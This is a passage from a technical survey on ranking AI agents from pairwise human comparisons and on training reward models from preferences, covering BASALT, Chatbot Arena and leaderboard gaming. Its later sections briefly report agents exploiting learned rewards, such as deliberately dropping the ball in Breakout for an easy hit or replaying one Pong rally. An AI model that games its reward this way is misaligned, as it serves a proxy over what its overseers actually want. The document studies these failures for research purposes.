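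The best rule depends on how noisy the judges are. In simulations with different numbers of items, budgets and noise levels, Jayasinghe and colleagues found that an entropy rule recovered the ranking best when noise was low to moderate. At the highest noise levels, the knowledge-gradient rule designed to separate the scores did better. With moderate noise, replacing 30 percent of the answers with random ones made the ranking only slightly worse. The ranking evidently stays fairly accurate despite a fair number of wasted comparisons, which is another reason to expect only modest gains from avoiding them.

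If ten judges open the page within the five minutes or so that one comparison takes, a rule that always shows the highest-scoring pair will give all ten the same one, because no answer has come in to change the scores. Drawing pairs at random, with higher-scoring pairs more likely to be drawn, largely avoids this.

### How selection distorts win rates

When a rule chooses which pairs to judge, simple win rates can mislead because they depend on which opponents an agent meets. Suppose an agent beats a close rival half the time and a weak agent 90 percent of the time. If it meets each equally often, it wins 70 percent of its matches. If the rule shows the close rival in four out of five matches, it wins only 58 percent, although it is just as good. If the rule finds well-matched opponents for every agent, all the win rates move towards 50 percent, which makes the best agents look average.

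Weighting each answer by one over the probability of showing that pair removes the distortion. In 100 matches, the agent meets the rival 80 times and wins 40, and each of those 80 matches has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. It meets the weak agent 20 times and wins 18, and each of those 20 matches has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted wins come to 50 + 90 = 140 out of a total weight of 200, or 70 percent again.

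A Bradley–Terry fit already accounts for opponents' strength, so it is affected less. It still needs the weights if the model is only roughly true, which is why Chatbot Arena used them.

A subtler bias arises when earlier answers decide whether a pair gets another comparison. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the newcomer gets a second match only if it wins the first. Its record will be 0 out of 1 half the time, 1 out of 2 a quarter of the time, and 2 out of 2 a quarter of the time. Its average win rate is therefore 37.5 percent instead of 50, because a second match can offset a lucky win but never an unlucky loss.

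Weights cannot correct this, because the newcomer never gets a second match after a loss, so there are no answers to weight. If the rule instead gave the newcomer a second match after one loss in five, those answers could count five times and the total would be right on average. A pool should therefore give every pair some chance of appearing. Jayasinghe and colleagues do this by occasionally choosing a pair at random, and use it to prove that their estimates approach the true scores as comparisons accumulate. The chance should not be tiny, because a pair that appears one time in a hundred gets a weight of 100, and a single careless judge could move the ranking.

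All this requires a record of how likely each pair was to be chosen when the judge saw it. BEDD's answer file has no field for this probability. Someone who reuses the pool can fit latent scores to it, but raw win rates may be misleading.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. For essays and other school work, Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 sets of comparisons which suggests that about ten comparisons per piece are generally enough for a reliable scale. BEDD has far more, with roughly 90 per agent and task. A fixed budget is easy to plan and pay for, but it uses as many comparisons on an obvious ranking as on a difficult one.

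For BASALT, Shah and colleagues planned to continue until the TrueSkill scores were certain enough for "a reasonably stable ranking", but they didn't name a threshold. Jia and colleagues checked after every ten new comparisons and stopped when the three latest rankings all had a rank correlation above 0.95 with one another and the average uncertainty had fallen from 0.83 to 0.3 or less. They did not test their selection and stopping rules against random pairs.

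A correlation of 0.95 still allows many changes in rank. If 20 generators swapped places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation would be 0.985. Ten new comparisons can also hardly change a ranking based on a hundred old ones, even if that ranking is wrong. The limit on uncertainty is therefore the more important half of the rule.

Educational researchers often measure scale separation reliability, *G*²/(1 + *G*²), where *G* is the spread of the scores divided by their typical error. If the spread is twice the typical error, the reliability is 0.8. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite the researcher Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing inflates this reliability, which would make it a poor signal for when to stop. They propose a measure that compares the spread of the estimated scores with their uncertainty under the Bayesian model. In their simulations, this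 measure rose with the accuracy of the ranking.

A developer should not check the results periodically and stop as soon as the new agent is significantly ahead. With a single test at the usual 5 percent level, two equally good agents will appear different 5 percent of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is about 19 percent. The developer can avoid this by deciding the number of comparisons in advance, or by using a stopping rule that depends only on how uncertain the scores are, not on which agent is ahead.

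## How far the judgements can be trusted

BASALT's judges called 80 percent of comparisons a draw in 2021 but only 37 percent in 2022 (1,135 of 3,049). Either the new judges looked more closely or the new agents were easier to tell apart. Only closer looking would give people who reuse the 2022 answers a reason to trust them more.

### Different judges and different agents

In 2021 the organisers hired a small group of contractors to judge the agents. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for the thousands of comparisons behind the ranking, an average of hundreds each. In 2022, 65 Mechanical Turk workers judged the agents. About ten of them gave more than 100 answers each, and the most active gave 10 percent of the total, so no single person's taste could decide the ranking. Milani and colleagues caution that this change of judges may explain why there were fewer draws.

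But the agents had changed too. Teams in 2022 started from a network that could already walk around and explore, and their agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The 2022 pool also included two human experts and an agent that pressed random keys, who are not on the 2021 leaderboard. These three are in 45 of the 136 possible pairs, and many of those pairs are easy to judge. If the website had shown all pairs equally often and none of the 45 had ever ended in a draw, the draw rate among the other pairs would still have been only 56 percent. The extra competitors probably explain some of the fall in the draw rate from 80 percent, but not all of it.

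The organisers could have separated the two explanations by having both groups of judges watch the same recordings. They did not do this, so the lower draw rate is weak evidence that the 2022 judges were better.

### What the screening caught

Judges in 2022 needed a good record on Mechanical Turk and a score of 65 percent on the Minecraft quiz. The quiz was not demanding, because ticking its boxes at random would score 50 percent on average.

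Milani and colleagues then read the written justifications and looked for duplicates and irrelevant text. They removed 417 answers, 12 percent of those submitted. The workers who gave these answers had passed the earlier checks, so a good record did not guarantee careful work. The organisers found the justifications substantially helpful for spotting bad answers and recommend asking for them in future competitions.

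Leaving the bad answers in would have made the agents look more alike. Suppose one agent beats another in 80 percent of decisive comparisons, but 12 percent of the answers are picked at random between the two. The better agent would appear to win 76 percent of the time, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale would shrink from 1.39 to about 1.17. The ranking would usually stay the same, but separating close agents would take more comparisons.

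Reading justifications catches people who paste the same text into every form. It is less likely to catch someone who skips through both videos and then submits a plausible sentence, which a language model can now write for them. Outsiders can check the organisers' decisions because Milani and colleagues released all the responses and an anonymised list of the workers they rejected.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

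Removing a careless judge also throws away that judge's good answers. A statistical model can instead estimate how reliable each judge is and count the answers accordingly. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each judge *r* a quality *q*ᵣ between 0 and 1. With probability *q*ᵣ the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise the judge flips a coin:

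P(judge *r* prefers A to B) = *q*ᵣ × *g*A/(*g*A + *g*B) + (1 − *q*ᵣ) × 1/2

Here *g*A and *g*B are the strengths of the two agents. Nobody knows the strengths or the qualities at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Start with a guess for every agent's strength and every judge's quality.
2. For each answer, calculate the probability that it was a real judgement and not a coin flip. If *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer the judge gave, this is *qp* / (*qp* + (1 − *q*)/2).
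3. Set each judge's quality to roughly the average of these probabilities over the judge's answers.
4. Estimate the strengths again, with each answer counting in proportion to its probability of being real.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

The table shows how much an answer counts when the current strengths give A an 80 percent chance of beating B.

| Judge's quality | Weight if the judge picks A | Weight if the judge picks B |
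|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A surprising answer counts for a lot if it comes from a good judge but hardly matters if it comes from a poor one. Mild prior assumptions keep the model from rating a judge as extremely good or poor after only a few answers.

Two earlier methods each did part of this. Caron and Doucet's 2012 Bayesian Bradley–Terry model treats all judges alike. Crowd-BT, from 2013, estimates judges' reliability, but its fitting procedure is not guaranteed to converge on an answer. Aczel and colleagues compared all three methods on judgements of 28 image compression programs. They repeatedly sampled the judges at random and counted how often each method's top program matched the one on the official leaderboard of a 2024 contest.

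| Method | All judges | Screened judges | Unscreened judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Bradley–Terry | 75.3% | 98.9% | 23.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 85.5% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| New method | 99.3% | 99.9% | 61.4% |

The screened judges had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display. Screening alone raised the ordinary model from 75.3 to 98.9 percent, almost as much as the new method did with all judges included. With only screened judges, estimating their quality added just one percentage point. The new method also barely improved the rest of the ranking. With all judges included, its ranking had a correlation of 0.9211 with the official one, compared with 0.9205 for the ordinary model.

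Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck during this research, and Mabyduck paid for the study that produced these judgements. The paper discloses both facts. Mabyduck's services include ranking and rating judges with models of this type. The largest gain on other data, from 57 to 77 percent, was on a dataset that Aczel and Wattenhofer had published earlier. On HUMAINE, a collection of more than 100,000 comparisons of language models, the gain was from 97.4 to 98.5 percent. A test by people with no stake in the method would therefore be useful.

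BEDD's judges gave 47 answers each on average, while the crowd workers in the image study gave fewer than 40 each, so BEDD should have enough answers per judge to use the method. Draws are a bigger obstacle, because they make up more than a third of BEDD's answers and the formula allows only two outcomes. The formula would need to be extended to handle them.

### What judges reward besides success

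A careful judge can still reward something other than success. In one waterfall comparison in BEDD, the judge rewarded competent movement, writing that neither player finished the task but that the winner at least seemed to know how to move around. In an animal pen comparison, the judge praised one player for meeting every requirement and added that the other behaved like a bot, which the judge may have counted as a fault in itself.

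In 2021 the organisers tried to separate human-likeness from success by offering a separate prize for the most human-like agent. Judges compared the same kinds of videos, this time for human-likeness. KAIROS won both this prize and the competition. Judges may have favoured KAIROS because it moved like a person, or it may have looked human because it was good at the tasks, and the two results alone cannot show which.

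An experiment with the card game Hanabi measured how far people's opinion of an agent depends on its results. Hanabi players work as a team, cannot see their own cards and may give each other only a few kinds of hint. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that 241 people each played with two of eight programs and rated the teamwork. The correlation between the team's score and the rating was 0.35, which means the score accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings. When a program that played at random was excluded, the correlation fell to 0.20 and the share of variation to 4 percent. The participants had good reason to care about the score, because they earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged.

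Visible mistakes seem to have hurt the ratings. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 percent of the presses that followed a program playing a card, the program could have known the card was unplayable. Such mistakes made up about 1 percent of moves or less when the programs played one another. Siu and colleagues suggest that these mistakes may explain the low ratings of two programs that had scored very well with other programs as partners.

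The study used only eight programs, so it cannot show which of their many differences people disliked. Its participants rated partners they had played with, while BASALT's judges watched videos of agents they had never played with. A judge who sees an agent walk into a wall may still react as the participants did, even if the agent goes on to build the better house.

In text arenas such as Chatbot Arena, length and formatting raise a similar problem. A long answer with headings and lists can look thorough whatever its content. A person who asks a question because they don't know the answer may also be unable to tell a confident mistake from a correct reply. One remedy is to add measured features of style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

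P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B + β(*x*A − *x*B))))

Here *x* measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and the fit estimates β together with the scores. If β were 0.3, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival would win 57 percent of the time. The scores *s*A and *s*B then show how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. The operators of Chatbot Arena added this kind of correction in 2024 for length, headings, lists and bold text, and found that length mattered most.

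The correction can remove too much. If some answers are longer because they contain a useful extra step, voters are right to prefer them, but the correction will attribute part of that preference to length. It also works only if the same competitor's answers vary. If one model always wrote long answers and another always wrote short ones, no number of votes between them could show whether voters liked the length or the content. The method would therefore be hard to use on BEDD, where each agent has only eleven recordings per task and tends to behave much the same way in all of them.

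### When judges want different things

Judges can disagree because their tastes differ, not only because they make errors. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer a small, neat house and 40 percent prefer a large, ambitious one, and each would give the same answer every time. The agent that builds the neat house wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of 0.41. It would get the same lead if all the judges had the same taste but found the houses so hard to tell apart that they chose the neat one only 60 percent of the time. The score can't be used to distinguish these cases, even though in the first, 40 percent of the judges would always be better served by the agent in second place.

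Estimating the judges' reliability can make this worse. The method of Aczel and colleagues identifies poor judges mainly by their disagreement with the common ranking. In the example of the two houses, the data fit best if the 40 percent of judges in the minority are all guessing, so their real opinions would count for almost nothing and the neat builder would appear to win nearly every time. This does little harm when judges differ mostly in attention, as they may when looking for faults in compressed images. It is riskier when a task asks for a "beautiful" waterfall, because judges may also differ in taste.

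A group can check whether disagreements come from taste or carelessness by showing some judges the same pair twice, several days apart. Careless judges will often change their answers, while judges with different tastes will repeat theirs and keep disagreeing with one another. If the judges fall into clear camps, the group can publish a ranking for each. Milani and colleagues asked separately about location, style and harm to the village, which partly helps because a user who cares most about the village can look at the answers to that question instead of the overall verdict.

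### What can go wrong in an open arena

In an open arena, anyone can vote, including people with an interest in the result. BASALT used open voting for the first phase of its 2021 competition. The competition page on its host platform, AIcrowd, invited visitors and competitors to compare agents, and each comparison earned them one entry in a $500 lottery. This rewarded people for making more comparisons, regardless of how much care they took. For the final phase, the organisers planned to pay contractors who were not competing, to reduce sabotage and noise.

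The final ranking was completely different from the one on the public leaderboard. Shah and colleagues explain that the leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, so the difference is not evidence of cheating. But the leaderboard misled the competitors, who had no other independent measure of whether a change had improved their agent.

Larger arenas have many more votes, but the leading models can be so close that a few votes decide their order. For a model with 8,000 votes, all against evenly matched opponents, turning one loss into a win raises its score by about 0.0005, or 0.09 Elo points, so about twelve changed votes can erase a lead of one Elo point. Luck alone typically moves the number of wins by about 45, so a lead that small is not secure. In BEDD, an agent has only about 50 decisive comparisons per task, and a single reversed answer can move its score by 14 Elo points.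 On any open site, people who can recognise a competitor's work can also vote for it whatever its quality.

Developers can influence a ranking without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies 27 private versions of a language model that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A few developers could test many versions and withdraw scores they did not like. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would score about two standard errors too high on average. That is an advantage of about 22 Elo points with 1,000 votes per version, or about 8 points with 8,000. The operators could remove this advantage by counting only votes cast after the release. If the versions differed in quality, choosing the best would be ordinary product development, although it would select for whatever Arena voters like.

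The paper also reports that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed models. Showing a model more often gives its developer more data on what visitors ask and prefer, though it does not in itself raise the model's Bradley–Terry score. The paper estimates that even limited extra data of this kind could improve results by up to 112 percent on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same sort of requests. That gain may not carry over to other uses. The paper also concludes that removing models has contributed to unreliable rankings.

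The operators replied that any developer could submit models, and that one developer's choice to submit more did not mean the others had been treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about access but not the statistical problem, since a developer who publishes only the best of many scores gains from luck even if everyone else may do the same. The paper's corresponding authors work at Cohere, which builds language models and so also has an interest in how the site ranks them.

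### When a higher rank does not show a better agent

Small differences are hard to interpret even when automatic tests replace human judges. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems scored by automatic tests. Two leading entries solved 79.2 and 78.8 percent of the problems, a difference of two problems.

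The problems come from 12 software projects, and some projects supply many more than others. Huang tested whether one agent would still be ahead of another if every project counted equally. For a clear winner, he required a lead of at least two percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, only five had a clear winner, and the result for one more depended on how much weight each project got. The other 39 differences were too small or too uncertain to identify a winner.

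Testing 45 pairs also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. If all ten agents were equally good, about two pairs would still be expected to show a significant difference at the 5 percent level. When Huang corrected for this, none of the 45 pairs had a clear winner.

These numbers do not show that the top ten agents are equally good. Some of the 39 pairs failed because their gap was below two points, a threshold that Huang chose for lack of a more specific one. Weighting small and large projects equally probably also widened the intervals. Agents that are further apart are easier to separate. In a comparison of four web agents, four of the six pairs had a clear winner.

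The choice of judge can also change which agent ranks first. Among those web agents, human experts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top, while an automated judge preferred GPT-4o. How an agent is run can matter even more. On one set of simulated telephone-company tasks, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42 to 99 percent across four ways of running the test.

Huang therefore recommends that leaderboards publish the choices behind a ranking and report cost and speed separately from the score. The table applies his recommendations to adding an agent to the BASALT pool.

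| What to state | For a new BASALT agent |
|---|---|
| What competed | The version of the agent, its settings and any limits on its actions |
| Which tasks count, and how much | For example, all four tasks equally, on the eleven published worlds |
| Who judged | How the group found and screened the judges, how many answers it removed and how many were draws |
| What the comparisons cover | Which anchor agents the newcomer met, and in which worlds |
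| How uncertain the result is | An interval that allows for several judges having watched the same recording |
| The smallest lead that matters | For example, winning 55 percent of decisive comparisons |
| How many pairs the claim covers | One named rival, such as GoUp, or all 17 rated agents |

The last row affects how strong the evidence must be. A developer who names GoUp as the rival in advance can use an ordinary 95 percent interval. A developer who compares the newcomer with all 17 agents and announces every significant win needs a stricter standard. With ordinary intervals, the chance of finding at least one false difference could be as high as 58 percent even if the newcomer were equal to all of them.

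## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A team can use judges' comparisons to train an agent, in addition to ranking it. The team fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the rewards the model predicts. Earlier researchers had tried this on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues made it work with large neural networks in 2017, and current versions still follow their outline.

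### The training loop

The method trains two networks side by side, the policy and the reward model:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of one or two seconds from recordings of this behaviour and pairs them.
3. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" pairs and stores the others with their answers.
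4. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the stored answers.
5. The policy goes on training with the updated rewards, and the loop repeats.

In the 2017 experiments these steps ran at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a judge. People saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest.

The judges answered more questions early in training, because the policy needs a usable reward from the start. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of questions then fell gradually but never reached zero, because an improving agent keeps reaching situations that the reward model has not been trained on.

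Christiano and colleagues also had to remove clues about the goal from the environments. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters, even if nobody gives it a reward. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and they blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

### The loss, with an example

Write r̂ for the reward that the model predicts at one step. The prediction for a pair of clips is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the summed rewards of the two clips as the latent scores:

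P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σr̂ over clip 1 − Σr̂ over clip 2)))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the judge's actual answer:

loss = −Σ (*y* log P + (1 − *y*) log(1 − P))

The outer sum runs over all stored pairs, and *y* is 1 if the judge chose clip 1, 0 if the judge chose clip 2, and 0.5 if the judge called them equal.

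Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip 1 and 1.0 for clip 2. The model then predicts a 73 percent chance that the judge will pick clip 1. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the judge picks clip 1, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the judge picks clip 2. Training lowers the loss by changing the predicted rewards of individual steps. If the judge picks clip 1, training raises the rewards in clip 1 and lowers those in clip 2, and the slope of the loss has size 0.27 for every step. If the judge picks clip 2, the directions reverse and the size is 0.73.

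The loss from a wrong answer grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the other answer, so a judge who presses the wrong key on an obvious pair could distort the model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that judges answer at random 10 percent of the time, and replaced P with 0.9P + 0.05, which keeps the loss from any single answer below 3.0.

### What the 2017 experiments found

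The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. They then tried behaviours that had no reward function.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert |
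| Backflips by the Hopper robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg by the Half-Cheetah robot | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

Judges took three to five seconds per pair, so the backflip needed less than an hour of human time and an Atari game about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about 36 dollars in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about 25 dollars in computing.

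They also ran the method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, except on one task, where they were better. On that task, the researchers had told people to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, which helped the robot learn more than the original reward function's bonus for staying upright did. Robots trained with 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than those trained with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually comes just before success.

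The evidence for human judges is weaker than it appears in the table. Each task had a single run with human answers, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. The researchers themselves judged the backflip and the other two new behaviours, and the videos were the only measure of success.

The most important result for a shared pool in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came from gathering all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played the same rally over and over. A program answered the comparisons without error, but they covered only early behaviour, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. A stored pool has much the same limitation, since its judges finished before the new agent began to train.

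### Starting from demonstrations

An untrained agent presses keys at random, which gives judges little to choose between, and in some games it never reaches anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore had the agent imitate a few recorded games played by an expert before the comparisons began. They kept the recordings in its training data afterwards.

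They tested this on nine Atari games with between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which both require long exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, it did better with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons than with the most comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games.

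Demonstrations hurt when the expert was poor. In Enduro, the agent outplayed the expert in every condition, and the recordings held it back.

Most of these runs again used a program as the judge. In the runs with human judges, the reward model sometimes learned a different goal from the game's. The judges of Montezuma's Revenge penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. A hard-to-specify task would have no score to reveal such a difference.

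The learning algorithm also matters a good deal. Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored about 1,400 in the racing game Enduro from 3,400 comparisons, while the 2017 agent had scored 0 from 3,300. In the shooting game Beamrider, the 2017 agent scored 10,000 and the later agent 4,000. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the comparisons or the reward model were at fault.

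### What has changed since

The formula and the loss from both studies are still used almost unchanged, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry version the canonical way to build a reward model. The main change is what people compare. Training from pairwise comparisons has become central to language models, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes, and there people usually compare two answers to the same request.

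The reward model is now often a large language model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has an extra output that produces one number, usually at the last token (the final piece of text). That number scores the whole answer, so the model no longer adds up rewards for separate steps.

Research on robots has stayed closer to the original method. *Preference VLM* (2025) still alternates between updating the reward function and updating the policy. It adds a network that processes images and text, but that network's own reward for a door-opening task was noisy and tracked the robot's progress poorly.

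### What comparisons cannot settle

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the total rewards of two equally long clips by the same amount. The difference between the totals does not change, so the judges' answers cannot be used to determine the constant. Programs usually set it by convention, for instance by making the average reward over the stored clips zero.

The constant does no harm if every episode has the same length, but a BASALT agent decides when to stop. Suppose the reward model gives 10 points for stopping in a cave, and the agent finds one after 600 of its 3,600 steps. If the model also adds 0.01 to every step, stopping at once earns 16 points, while waiting in the cave until the last step earns 46. If it instead subtracts 0.01 from every step, the agent does better to quit immediately than to look for a cave that takes more than 1,000 steps to find. All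 these rewards would fit the judges' comparisons of clips of equal length equally well.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to treat a finished episode as if it continued forever in a state with zero reward. This fixes the zero point for the other rewards, so the choice of when to stop no longer depends on an arbitrary convention.

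Rewards can also differ in less obvious ways and still fit the same answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what unlimited comparisons would leave undetermined about a reward. Comparisons of whole attempts can't reveal potential shaping, the form of shaping reward that never changes which policy is best. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the factor by which later rewards count less. Over a whole attempt, the added amounts cancel except for the starting state's term. If that term is the same for every starting state, every attempt's total changes by the same amount. An agent trained on either reward in the same environment should learn the same behaviour.

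Comparisons of clips of every length, including single steps and empty clips, would determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. This result depends on judges making errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. How often they disagree then shows how much two clips differ in reward, while judges who never made errors would reveal only which clip has the higher reward.

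When outcomes are uncertain, an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose an agent can build a plain house worth 10, or attempt a grand one that collapses half the time and is then worth nothing. If the finished grand house is worth 11, the attempt is worth 5.5 on average and the agent should build the plain one. If it is worth 100, the attempt is worth 50 on average and the agent should make it. An error-free judge would prefer the finished grand house to the plain one in both cases, so the agent can't choose correctly from that preference alone. Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem with Seaquest, where the reward model failed to learn how much more the agent earned by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

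Comparisons also don't determine the reward for events that are impossible in the training environment. If a simulated robot can never drop a cup, a reward model trained there will have no data on how to score a real robot that does. Skalse and colleagues calculate what remains uncertain with unlimited data, and a limited number of comparisons will leave much more uncertain.

### Clips or whole episodes

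The judges in BEDD gave one verdict on two complete attempts, each up to 14,400 steps long, while clips in the 2017 robot experiments had 15 to 60 steps. Fitting the summed formula to a BEDD verdict pushes up the estimated reward equally for every step of the winning attempt, whether the agent is finishing its roof or looking at the sky.

Only further comparisons can show whether finishing a roof or staring at the sky led people to prefer an agent. If losing agents also stare at the sky, the increases and decreases in the predicted reward for that behaviour cancel, while the increases for finishing a roof add up. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this problem as a general challenge, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. Asking people to compare single actions would avoid it, but they would have to foresee where each action leads.

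Clips narrow the search and are quick to judge. An average BEDD comparison took 5.4 minutes, in which a judge could answer roughly 80 questions about clips at four seconds per question. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time rose in proportion to clip length. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

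A short clip leaves out context, though. Two seconds of digging beside a village path could show an agent levelling a building site or wrecking a garden. Short clips could be confusing even in Q*bert, a simple game, which may be why the agent failed there with human judges. People may also reward a clip for what they expect to happen next. Ibarz and colleagues found that their judges preferred clips in which the agent appeared to be exploring in particular directions, which trapped the agent in repeating the same movements without making progress.

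In theory, comparisons of whole episodes can be enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that does this, with the same kind of guarantee on the number of episodes needed as an algorithm that sees each episode's total reward. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and depends on how noisy their choices are, so it does not show that 3,049 comparisons of Minecraft videos would be enough. For a task like the village house, it seems sensible to compare clips for skills such as placing blocks, and whole attempts for style and location, which no clip can show.

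### Getting more from each comparison

Asking only about pairs on which several reward models disagree can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the three predictions varied most. If the networks give clip 1 a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being preferred, an answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give it 50 percent, the clips are probably about equally good, and the program leaves the pair out.

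On some of the 2017 tasks, this selection did worse than random pairs. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement, and since the extra networks slowed down training, they went back to random pairs. Three networks trained on overlapping answers can easily make the same mistake.

Better early behaviour seems to help more. *RIME* (2024) pretrains the agent by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states before anyone judges it, so the first clips show a range of behaviour instead of random twitching. Demonstrations serve the same purpose and also show the agent what to aim for.

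Programs can produce some comparisons automatically. Ibarz and colleagues paired each of the agent's early clips with a random clip from the expert and recorded the expert's as better, which added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. The judge in these runs was again a program. The extra comparisons helped in the games that needed exploration and hurt in Breakout, where the expert had played badly. The NotYourRL team, which placed third in the 2021 BASALT competition, built on this method.

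Each time the 2018 agent learned from a stored experience, the program recalculated its reward with the latest reward model, so new answers also changed what the agent learned from old play. Old comparisons can also help, but they describe what the agent used to do. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes also comparing answers to different requests. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, so judges should pick the better one more often. In BASALT, this could mean comparing houses from different worlds. The paper's proof assumes that, for the same gap in quality, people judge answers to different requests as reliably as answers to the same request. This is doubtful when one village is in a desert and the other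 in a forest.

### Does the Bradley–Terry assumption fit?

Agent rankings and reward models use the same formula, but rankings have far more comparisons for each item scored. Sun and colleagues count more than 26,000 comparisons per model in a later version of Chatbot Arena. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. Reward modelling works only because the network learns from features that many answers share.

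The formula assumes that each answer has a fixed true quality, that each judge adds a personal bias, and that the judge always picks the answer that then seems better. The result is the Bradley–Terry model if the differences in bias follow a logistic curve, and a model like the one behind TrueSkill if they follow a bell curve. There is little evidence that either curve describes real judges, but the choice of curve probably matters less than the assumption of a single true quality.

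That assumption fails when preferences are circular, because no reward model with a single output can capture them all, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026). It also fails when judges have different tastes. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers cannot identify the groups of tastes from pairwise answers alone and need rankings of at least three items. Milani and colleagues suggested having judges watch several agents at once to save money, which would also supply such rankings.

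A more practical weakness is that a comparison shows which option a person preferred, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most winning answers happen to be polite, the model may learn to value politeness more everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. A reward model for houses could likewise learn to value torches if the better builders happened to place more of them.

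The formula is still useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation whose advantage is that it gives a simple loss, and an approximation is enough for many purposes.

### The main alternatives

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. They train a classifier to predict, from an answer alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's confidence as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, classifiers mostly did better than Bradley–Terry models at picking the best of 500 answers. Existing reward models replaced the human judges, so the experiment does not show how well the classifiers would work with human comparisons.

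The argument also applies poorly to agents that collect reward step by step, such as a Minecraft agent, because the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. For example, two steps worth 3 each total 6, while a step worth 5 followed by one worth 0 totals 5. Squaring every reward keeps the individual steps in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher total, 25 to 18.

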